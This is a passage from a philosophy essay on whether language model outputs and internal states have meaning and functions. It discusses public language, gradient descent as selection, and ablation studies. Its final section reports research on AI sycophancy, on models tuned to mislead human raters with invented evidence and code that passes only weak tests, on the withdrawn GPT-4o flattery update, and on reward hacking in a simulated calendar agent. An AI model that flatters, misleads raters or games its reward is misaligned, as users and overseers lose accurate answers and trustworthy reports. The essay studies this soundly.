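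Deference is the least secure of the three. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites evidence that chatbots often back down from a correct answer when a user challenges it. A chatbot that would accept the correction about the tattoo might accept the opposite correction just as easily, and if it gives way to everyone, it is not deferring to experts.

Social externalism also has a smaller role in Butlin's argument than public meaning has in Grindrod's. For Butlin, a public word only helps to determine which concepts are involved in states that a system already has because of its job, so the word "rash" could not give GPT-3 any states about skin. On Grindrod's view, GPT-3's word "rash" could refer to rashes even without such states. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his position.

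### Does a word need a speaker who means something by it?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models have either kind of content. They argue that a word means something on a particular occasion only if its user has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her words also have a true interpretation. They conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant countless things in countless possible languages.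 Something has to connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do it.

These attitudes can be implicit. Sita has two concepts associated with "bat", and the one that leads her to speak determines what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have anything similar. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match units of meaning, and it starts with the same vector for both senses of "bat". The same kind of network can also learn to process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in it registers that its vectors stand for words. Readers find the output useful because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers supply this way "ersatz".

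Stone and Stojnić reply that words don't depend on intentions in this way even when people use them. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The answer is false and loses the point. If intention fixed the meaning, "rats" would have meant cats, and if a word had no meaning without the right intention, the answer would have been neither true nor false.

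They propose that the word someone produces depends on which item their brain selected from its store of words, and on where that item came from. English has two words spelled "racket". One goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the other began as an imitation of noise. Someone who says "racket" produces the first word if the item their brain selected traces back to the first origin. This also explains the case of Sita, whose brain selected the word for the animal. The quiz separates this explanation from the one based on intention, because there the intention and the selected word differ, and the utterance has the meaning of the selected word.

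Language models also seem to select between words with the same spelling. The starting vector for "bat" is always the same, but a mechanism called attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. Suppose "bat" starts as (1, 1), where the first number goes with animals and the second with sport, while "cave" is (2, 0) and "umpire" is (0, 2). Averaging "bat" with one neighbour gives (1.5, 0.5) near "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) near "umpire". Real models do something far more complicated, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that the models' activations distinguish fine-grained senses of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about the single vector therefore applies only to the first step of processing.

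This reply makes a model's words depend on its internal states after all, but only in a limited way. We may need to look at a model's activations to find out which "bat" it has produced, but the activations only have to connect the output to earlier uses of one word and not the other. They don't have to represent bats.

The case for public meaning is weaker for words that depend on context, such as "that" or "tall", than for words like "dog". If a model writes "Malik is quite tall", what counts as tall depends on whether Malik is being compared with five-year-olds or adults, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only a speaker's intention can settle this. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle much of what such words mean in context. In their example, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people who hear the sentence with normal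 intonation take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker plainly meant Thatcher. Grindrod is more cautious, because accounts that do without intentions often appeal to gestures, intonation or what is visible nearby, and a language model has little or no access to these.

### Alien contents

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what fixes the meaning of an AI system's output when the system is not a speaker in the ordinary sense. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Nothing in the network's basic design makes this number a measure of creditworthiness, since the same program might have learned to assess people's politics if it had been trained on other data. They answer that the score gets its meaning from external facts, including the system's causal history, which in this case includes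 millions of scores that human assessors had given to earlier applicants.

Existing theories of this kind assume human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever try to keep their structure while removing what is specific to people. For instance, Evans suggested that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can refer to the main source of some body of information it received in training, whether or not it has beliefs.

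Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model might refer to a famous boxer whenever it used the name "Muhammad", even when telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score. An account based on lineages can avoid this result, because the customer's name has its own history, which reaches the model through the prompt.

In their later paper *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest that AI systems may have contents that no human language can express. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a single factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be real and important even though it fits no human category. A map-making system that kept redesigning its own methods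 might go further and produce maps that nobody could recognise as maps.

The facts that fix an AI system's contents may also be alien. Cappelen and Dever say that even if GPT-3 outputs "snow is white", the grammar of English does not guarantee that the output has its English meaning. Its content might depend instead on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied much of the training text, collected and stored web pages.

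Cappelen and Dever accept that not just any fact can fix content. If someone says that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are, we can ask what the crystals have to do with snow. Anyone who proposes an unusual basis for content has to explain why it produces content at all, and Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what contents are for, such as guiding action or passing on information.

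This test favours the ordinary meaning of "snow is white". People use the model's sentences to find things out, and the history of English words explains why they can. It is much less clear how an archive's storage methods could help explain this. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever now also take chatbots' sentences to have their ordinary meanings. Alien content is more plausible for the factor behind the early deaths, since no existing word describes it.

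### Who decides new cases

If a public word fixes a concept, the concept's extension can differ from the cases its user would apply it to. Burge's patient applies "arthritis" to an ailment in his thigh, but doctors use the word only for ailments of the joints, so the ailment in his thigh is outside the extension of his own concept. Similarly, a language model may have learned mostly from texts in which ripe tomatoes are red. Whether it is correct to call a tomato reddened with gas "ripe" depends on what "ripe" means in English, not on which tomatoes the training texts described.

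Experts sometimes discover where a word applies. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. He held that our word "water" never applied to that liquid, even before chemists could have distinguished it from H₂O. In other cases experts decide where a word applies, as astronomers did in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto.

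A model whose training text ended in 2005 would still call Pluto a planet. The model is using an older meaning correctly if its word "planet" takes its meaning from the community that wrote the text, but is making a mistake if the word takes its meaning from the community that uses the model today. The word's past uses favour the older meaning, while a disposition to accept correction from astronomers would favour the current one.

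A speech community may also not settle exactly what a word applies to. A cook and a wholesaler can disagree about whether gassed tomatoes are ripe without either misusing English, and the model's word "ripe" is then no more definite than theirs. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of their words less determinate than a typical speaker's.

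### States that match no word

Public language can settle the content of an internal state only if the state is suitably connected to a word. A state that a chatbot uses both to interpret "rash" and to produce it might qualify. A researcher may label the fruit sorter's output unit "ripe", but the community's use of that word does not settle the unit's content, because the sorter uses no words. Researchers may also label a direction in a language model's activation space "deception" because it is active for texts about lying, but the direction has that word's public meaning only if something about the model connects the two.

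Many of a network's states have no obvious label. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of SmartCredit that has produced the number 13,483 and asks what the number indicates about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. On the public-language view, the bank may be right, because no community uses that unit's output to communicate. Shea's theory would allow the unit to represent something if its output helped the network perform its task.

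Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could sometimes learn an alien content by adopting a word for it. Suppose a system's red light flashes when it detects some unfamiliar feature, and we call things with that feature "gloobish". If "gloobish" means "having whatever feature the system picks out when its light flashes", we have learned almost nothing. The word would be more useful if it referred directly to the feature, as "beech" refers to beeches even for people who rely on experts to identify them.

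But then the word gets its meaning from the system's state, so the word cannot also give the state its content. Training, present use or later correction would have to do that. Otherwise, "gloobish" would apply to whatever made the light flash, and the system could never misapply the word.

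## Whether gradient descent is the kind of selection that gives functions

Training can fix the content of the "gloobish" state, or any other state, only if training is the kind of process that gives functions. Butlin, Shea, and Coelho Mollo and Millière all rely on the premise that it is. Williams objects in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* that philosophers have not adequately justified this premise. Gradient descent is not natural selection, but broader accounts of how functions arise may cover it.

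### A single step of training

Let w stand for all of a network's weights and L(w) for its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. One step of gradient descent replaces w with

w − η∇L(w).

The gradient ∇L(w) contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number. Each weight therefore moves in the direction that reduces the loss, and it moves further if the loss is more sensitive to it.

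To see this in the fruit sorter, suppose its output unit now gives a probability p that the fruit is ripe:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the units for redness, softness and fragrance, respectively, are active and 0 otherwise. Let y be 1 if the taster reports that the fruit is ripe and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss for such a task, the gradient for each weight is (p − y)xᵢ, the error multiplied by the activity of the unit that feeds the connection.

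If all three weights start at 0, then p = 0.5 for every fruit. The first fruit is red, soft and ripe but has no smell, so the error is −0.5. With η = 0.1, the weights for redness and softness rise to 0.05, and the weight for fragrance stays at 0 because its unit was inactive. The value of p for the same fruit is now about 0.52.

The training program never built a second sorter with different weights to compare with the first. A much better set of weights might exist elsewhere, but it doesn't affect the gradient descent step.

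### One network and no offspring

Biologists often describe natural selection with three conditions from Richard Lewontin: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Gradient descent doesn't meet the first condition because it works on a single set of weights. A company that trains ten networks and releases the best one selects among variants, but only after gradient descent has finished.

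In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation needs neither a population nor reproduction. He adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels of letters that must spell a particular phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to spell the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, and one lock is enough. Arthur calls a process cumulative selection if a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it.

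He thinks gradient descent is the kind of selection that gives functions. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, which makes the weights vary. Poor weights produce large gradients and change quickly, while good ones produce small gradients and last. The small learning rate keeps the weights close to their previous values at each step.

One objection is that the gradient steers the changes, whereas mutations are random. Arthur replies that selective breeding is also a biased search. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept the difference, but say it doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes optimise and so provide a standard of success.

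More precisely, the objection is that a selected-effect function is an effect an item has already had, while a gradient step makes a change because of an effect the change is expected to have. This would be a serious problem if training took only one step. But over thousands of steps, the strengthened connection affects the sorter's answers about new fruit, and if those answers are worse, later steps weaken it again. The connection's actual effects therefore help to explain its final weight.

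Another problem for Arthur's comparison is that a weight can have a small gradient either because it is close to its best value or because it has no effect on the loss. Both kinds of weight persist through training, so cumulative selection could explain why a whole network performs well without showing which of its parts have functions.

### Rocks, neurons and circuits

A theory about parts is more promising here. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, proposed that a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. Retention covers neurons, which do not reproduce, though some outlast others because of what they do.

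Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but a rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because they don't affect each other's chances of lasting. Critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, which do affect each other's chances. In 2024 he revised his theory to require that the members of a population affect each other through their use of common resources. Animals at a pool meet this condition when they drink water that others need or help each other reach it.

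*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* suggests one way to find a population inside a network. It treats the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the force that strengthens useful patterns and weakens others. The sorter's connections also share something like a resource, the error that remains to be corrected. Suppose the weight for redness has grown to 2.2 while the weight for softness is still 0. For a ripe fruit that is red and soft, p is already 0.9, so the error is only −0.1. The weight for softness gains 0.01 from this fruit instead of 0.05, because the connection for redness has already removed most of the error.

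But the connection for softness is still there, only weaker than it would have been, and differential retention requires some items to last while others disappear. Circuits, which are groups of units and connections that do a job together, are better candidates than single weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning (2025)* describes two strategies that develop in the same network. One uses examples in the prompt, and it develops faster but later fades. The other relies more on what training has stored in the weights. The two strategies compete and cooperate, as Garson's animals do. When the researchers changed the data so that the item being asked about exactly matched one of the examples in the prompt, the prompt-based strategy persisted.

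This comes close to what Garson requires, if the remaining error counts as a resource. Even so, many parts of a trained network may have no function on his theory, because they never had a rival.

### Learning from mistakes

Shea requires only that producing an outcome has helped, through learning, to dispose the system to produce it. The fruit sorter meets this condition, which does not require a population.

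Language models are less straightforward. Pre-training on a sentence about Australia's capital can raise the probability of "Canberra" even if the model has never produced that word. The text contains the right answer, and the gradient moves the model towards it. This resembles imitation, and Shea says that a person who picks up a habit just by watching others has not acquired it through feedback.

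However, Shea's definition also covers a disposition that persists because doing otherwise had bad results, and near misses that make later success more likely. In pre-training, the size of each correction depends on how much probability the model gave to the wrong tokens, so the model gets feedback on its own performance, which a person who only watches does not. Gradient descent therefore seems to satisfy Shea's condition in pre-training as well as in the sorter.

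The kind of feedback still affects which functions a system gets. In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin points out that reinforcement learning is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, while supervised learning is not. When a model learns to predict the next word in a text, training corrects it whether or not the word it predicted would have helped anyone.

### What does training keep?

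Training changes weights, but the states that might have content are activations, which last only while the network processes an input. The activation that the sorter produces for this morning's tomato did not exist during training, so it is hard to see how training could have selected it.

The frog's visual state raises the same problem. Natural selection preserved wiring that produces a burst of firing when a fly goes past, rather than any particular burst, and each burst has its function because the wiring has the function of producing it. Similarly, training keeps weights that dispose the sorter to produce a certain activation for ripe fruit. Millikan uses the term "derived function" for a function that something inherits from whatever produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* reports that critics doubt Millikan's theory can give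 functions to new traits, such as habits learned from rewards. If derived functions cover such traits, they should cover activations too.

Sometimes even the weights that do a job don't keep doing it. *Copying Before Suppression (2026)* reports earlier research that found a network's general method can remain stable during training while the components that carry it out change. *Circuit Condensation (2026)* describes the same thing in fine-tuning, where a circuit can keep its function while the attention heads that perform it change (attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones). Arthur mentions a parallel in nature, the modern nitrogen cycle, which has lasted about 2.7 billion years while the species that carry out its steps have changed greatly.

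This is harder for Garson than for Shea. If one head takes over from another, Garson has to explain what the new head has done to acquire its function. Shea can allow a change of component because he starts from what the whole network does and then asks which components explain its success.

### Useful parts and idle ones

A part of a network that never affects the loss receives no correction from gradient descent and can keep its random starting weights throughout training. Its presence in the trained network is therefore not evidence that it has a function.

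Many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A single weight wᵢ then becomes

(1 − ηλ)wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. The weight can stay away from zero only if the loss keeps pushing it back. If η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, an idle weight loses 0.01% of its size at each step. It has 37% left after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Weight decay thus makes a part's survival depend on its continued usefulness, which is what a selected-effect theory needs.

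Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which this may have happened. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it got them all right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on both. The parts that stored the memorised answers then disappeared. Weight decay would explain this, because once the general method gave the right answers, the stored answers no longer reduced the loss enough to maintain their weights.

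But weight decay cannot separate the function of a useful part from its side effects, just as selection that removes idle organs would still leave a heart that makes noise as well as pumping blood. Researchers often disable a part to find out what it contributes, an intervention called ablation.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits (2026)* reports such tests on three trained language models. Researchers looked for heads that track the previous token. These heads should matter for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after A B … A. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was right on artificial sequences of this kind.

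| Model | All heads working | Chosen heads disabled | Comparable random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result for Pythia is clear, although the model was poor at the task to begin with. In OLMoE, disabling random heads did most of the damage that disabling the chosen heads did, so the evidence that the chosen heads are special is much weaker. All three tests were run on finished models, so they don't show why training kept these heads.

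Repeating an ablation test during training gives a better idea of a part's history. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)* did this at each saved checkpoint, with 10,000 examples per ablation. Disabling most heads other than the induction heads seemed to improve the models' use of context, but those heads persisted, perhaps because they helped with something else.

*Copying Before Suppression* found a computation that temporarily hurts a model's performance on one task during training. The task is to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Midway through training, the model did worse than chance because it had already learned to copy the repeated name, but the computation that later suppresses this name was still weak. Copying names presumably helps with plenty of other text, which would explain why the copying computation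 survived. A researcher who tested only this task at this checkpoint would conclude that training had kept a useless computation.

### Which stretch of training counts

A state can also be useful for one purpose early in training and another later. *What needs to go right for an induction head? (2024)* examined a network with two layers of attention heads. At each checkpoint, the researchers cut the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output. These heads contributed directly to performance early in training but not by the end, when the second layer had become more important. In circuits of this kind, first-layer heads usually supply information that the second layer needs, so their purpose may well have changed.

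A feature's effect on a model's performance can fall and then rise during training. *Crosscoding Through Time (2025)* looked for features shared by checkpoints of Pythia-1B taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of text, and measured how much each feature affected performance at each checkpoint. One feature responds to singular nouns for women, such as "woman". The first checkpoint accounted for 55% of its total effect, the second for 10% and the third for 34%.

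Most selected-effect theorists would look to the recent past, as they do with a penguin's flippers. Shea calls his view a "very modern history" theory, because an individual's recent learning can create functions. For a network with weight decay, the arithmetic above shows roughly how recent the relevant past must be. With those settings, a state that made its last contribution 50,000 steps before training ended would have almost vanished. If the state is still strong, a more recent contribution must explain why. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay and extends the relevant past further back.

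Preference tuning does not cancel every function from pre-training, even though tuning comes last. A function does not lapse just because selection stops. If tuning leaves a state alone, pre-training still best explains why the state is there. The state loses its old function only if tuning keeps it for a different reason, just as the flippers lost theirs when selection kept them for swimming.

During the changeover, a state could have both functions. Garson accepts that functions can conflict. For instance, the brain's reward system may have evolved to make people seek food and sex, and then acquired the function of making one person seek cocaine during that person's lifetime. A state in a language model might likewise have the function of tracking common opinion from pre-training and the function of tracking the facts from tuning. When common opinion is wrong, the state would be accurate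 by one standard and inaccurate by the other. Teleosemantics would then give no single answer about whether the state is accurate, and would explain this by the conflict between its two functions.

### A test for one piece of information

To show that a state persisted because it carried a certain piece of information, researchers have to interfere with training itself. *Mode Dynamics (2026)* describes one way to do this. Researchers trained a small network on induction and identified the directions of weight change that most affected its behaviour. They then restarted from the same initial weights and removed those directions from every gradient. If U is a matrix whose columns are the removed directions, each gradient ∇ becomes

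∇ − UUᵀ∇.

The task had 1,080 possible sequences, 864 for training and 216 for testing, and the researchers used five random seeds. This method can show that a network needs certain changes to learn a skill, but not what information the resulting states must carry. The runs also ended at step 10,000, so a network that failed might have recovered later.

The 2024 study of induction heads came closer to testing whether the information a head carries affects learning. It forced a head to attend to particular tokens throughout training. Learning sped up whether the head always attended to the right token or always to the wrong one. A reliable mistake can be just as informative, since it rules out one of the options. This suggests that the information itself helped, rather than how the head carried it.

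A direct test on the fruit sorter could combine these ideas. Suppose researchers think training keeps the softness unit because it carries information about softness. Halfway through training, they make three copies of the sorter and continue training each on the same fruit with weight decay. They hold the unit's incoming weights fixed and measure how its connection to the output changes.

- In the first copy, the unit works normally.
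- In the second, each fruit gets the activation that the unit produced for another fruit, chosen at random. The unit is active just as often as before, but it carries no information about the fruit being sorted.
- In the third, the substitute activation comes from a random fruit that is equally soft. The unit still carries information about softness, but nothing else about this particular fruit.

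If the connection survives in the first and third copies but shrinks in the second, the information about softness explains why it persisted. If it shrinks in the third as well, training kept it for other information the unit carried, such as information about ripeness that softness alone does not provide. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment from several starting points, because another unit might replace this one in some runs.

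The test works only when some training examples have one property without the other. If every soft fruit had been bruised and no firm fruit had, a fruit that matched in softness would also match in bruising. The third copy would then preserve both pieces of information, and no swap among the training fruit could show which of them had maintained the connection.

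## Whether feedback selects for truth or for approval

In preference tuning, a test like the one for the softness unit would have to separate whether an answer is true from whether people approve of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate their argument with judges who rank answers solely by truth. Real raters have to rely on their own beliefs about what is true, and they may also reward answers that please them. If approval explains why a state persisted, the state may have the function of tracking approval.

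This function would still concern the world, since people's reactions are part of it. But the state behind a model's answers about Australia's capital would then be about what people like to hear, not about the capital. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user when it should not.

### One hundred comparisons

Suppose 100 users each ask a question and say what they think the answer is. Raters then compare two answers to each question, one true and one false. If the user is right, the true answer is also the one that agrees with the user, but if the user is wrong, raters must choose between a true answer that corrects the user and a false one that agrees.

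| The user is | Comparisons | Raters choose the true answer | Raters choose the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The raters chose the agreeable answer 88 times (76 + 12) and the true answer 84 times. They seem fairly reliable, but a model that always agreed with its user would do slightly better than one that always told the truth. The two models' answers would differ only for the 20 mistaken users.

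Even so, these ratings reward truth as well as agreement. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of an amount a for being true and an amount b for agreeing with the user. As in RLHF, the difference between two scores gives the log odds that raters choose one answer over the other. Then

a + b = log(76/4) ≈ 2.94 and a − b = log(8/12) ≈ −0.41,

so a ≈ 1.27 and b ≈ 1.67. If two answers agreed with the user equally, raters would choose the true one about 78% of the time.

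Tuning can turn raters' slight preference into a large change in a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light tuning makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Here raters favoured agreeing answers by 12 to 8, so the difference in reward is log(12/8) ≈ 0.41. If the model agreed with mistaken users half the time before tuning, the RLHF formula predicts that it will do so 60% of the time after tuning with β = 1, and 88% of the time with β = 0.2, which lets it move further from its starting point. If raters had instead favoured the corrections by 12 to 8, tuning with β = 0.2 would have reduced the rate to 12%. Under this formula, a model that never agreed with mistaken users before tuning would not start doing so.

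### What each theory would say

On Papineau's theory, a state that settles which of two answers the model gives represents the condition that ensures the resulting behaviour achieves its purpose. Tuning reinforced answers that raters chose, so the purpose of giving an answer was to have raters choose it. The state therefore represents that raters would prefer the answer, because that condition ensured they would choose it. Truth did not ensure this, since raters rejected 16 true answers, and neither did agreement with the user. Millikan's theory seems to give the state the same content, since approval explains why tuning kept this state, just as safety explains why the kimu kept theirs. On both theories, the state was accurate in the 12 cases where raters preferred a false answer to a correction.

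On Neander's theory, a state can represent only what it is sensitive to. The model cannot detect the raters' verdict, which comes after the answer, but it can detect whether an answer matches the opinion in the prompt. A state that responds to this match would represent the match itself. On Dretske's theory, the state's content depends on what it indicated when learning gave it control over the answer, which could well lead to the same result.

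Shea's theory allows different states in a model to represent truth and approval. Both truth and agreement affected the raters' choices, so neither was merely a sign of the other. One state might track the facts, a second the user's opinion, and a third, later in the processing, which answer the raters would prefer. The fruit sorter's states have a similar division of roles. This division seems the most plausible description of a sycophantic model. Such a model still needs the facts when a user has no opinion, so some of its parts can have the function of tracking capitals even if the function of the whole system is to please.

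On Williams's account, whether an answer is a mistake depends on what people use the model for. If a company deploys it to answer questions correctly, its agreeable but false answers are mistakes, regardless of what the raters rewarded.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about the determinacy of content are misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations. But reading a representation as "true" rather than "approved" changes the prediction about what the model will tell a mistaken user, which is a scientific reason to distinguish the two.

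### What real raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted a model much like the one with a and b to real ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's preference data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, far less than in the example above.

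They also tested cases like those of the 20 mistaken users. Crowd-workers read one of 266 misconceptions and chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with it and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

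More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than those results might imply and varies with who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of ratings. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, which raters who cared only about truth would also show. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

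Reward models show a similar mixture. Shapira and colleagues tested several of them on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

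### When raters want the truth

Raters who aren't looking for agreement can also reward false answers because they find them convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this by tuning models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

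| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before tuning | Wrong work approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After tuning, the models' work was barely more accurate, but people approved of it more often. People also became more confident in their mistakes, and rated more of the wrong answers to questions as correct with 100% confidence. The tuned models had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. These models were small by current standards, but the experiment shows that tuning can raise approval without improving accuracy much, even when the people judging are trying to reward only truth.

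Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what happens inside a model when training rewards satisfaction directly. They used a shopping assistant built on the small model Llama-3-8b. When its prompt showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before tuning and 67.9% afterwards. They estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question, and concluded that tuning had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

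This fits the suggestion that a sycophantic model can keep states that track the facts. It also suggests that tuning can weaken those states' control over the answer without removing them. It doesn't show that tuning gave the states their function, since they may have persisted from pre-training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so training a chatbot evidently need not make it very sycophantic. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it. This difference would not appear if the models' answers depended only on the facts, so something in the models seems to respond to how a user is likely to react. BusinessGreen's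 *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established facts about the climate when users objected.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began restoring an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

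The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. User approval therefore helped to select both the model's weights and the version that OpenAI released.

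Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's written specification for its models discourages sycophancy. If designers' intentions give a system its functions, the update malfunctioned when it flattered people. But on a selected-effect account, any state that persisted because flattery earned a thumbs-up was performing its function. Shea, who accepts both sources of function, could say that the model had two conflicting functions.

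### Rewards without a human rater

Some training signals depend on a test or another model instead of a person's verdict. When a computer runs a model's code, success depends on what the code does with particular inputs, not on how persuasive it looks. But the tests can still be a poor substitute for what the developers want. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two simple tests meant to imitate a hurried human rater. One tuned model's program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the full set, which had 34 tests on average, correctness improved and the judges approved wrong programs much less often.

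A formal proof succeeds if each step follows by the rules. The weak point is the statement to be proved. If someone mistranslated the intended theorem, the model earns its reward by proving something else. Shapira and colleagues say that a misdirected reward in such settings is best seen as a failure of specification, since a correct checker would distinguish good results from bad.

These rewards are good evidence that some states have the function of tracking how a program behaves or whether an inference is valid, but they have little bearing on states about rashes or capital cities. They also don't select for anything that doesn't affect the reward. In another version of the question-answering experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer. The model chose correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, since the reward didn't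 depend on them.

Developers can also have a second model judge answers by written principles. Success then depends on that model's verdict, so the facts matter only as far as the judge tracks them and the principles tell it to weigh them. Shapira and colleagues see such feedback as a way to avoid the biases of human raters, but it can introduce other biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. For "social harmony", it instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

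They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that favoured either one of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the first group and 36.93% in the second, a gap of 2.95 points, up from 0.34 after ten steps. The gap is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how written principles can select for approval, but not how often they do in practice.

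Finally, a model can earn a reward by completing a task in a software environment. Success depends on the state of that environment afterwards, such as its files or database contents. Suppose developers train an appointments agent in a simulated clinic and reward it if the user's calendar shows the dentist on Thursday. The agent could earn the reward by writing "dentist" in the calendar without rebooking anything. Checking the clinic's records would prevent this, but those records are simulated too, so success in training never depends on a real dentist. Wen and colleagues mention an older example, a boat in a computer game that learned to collect its reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Its success depended entirely on the state of the game, but not on the part its trainers cared about.

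### When approval carries the truth

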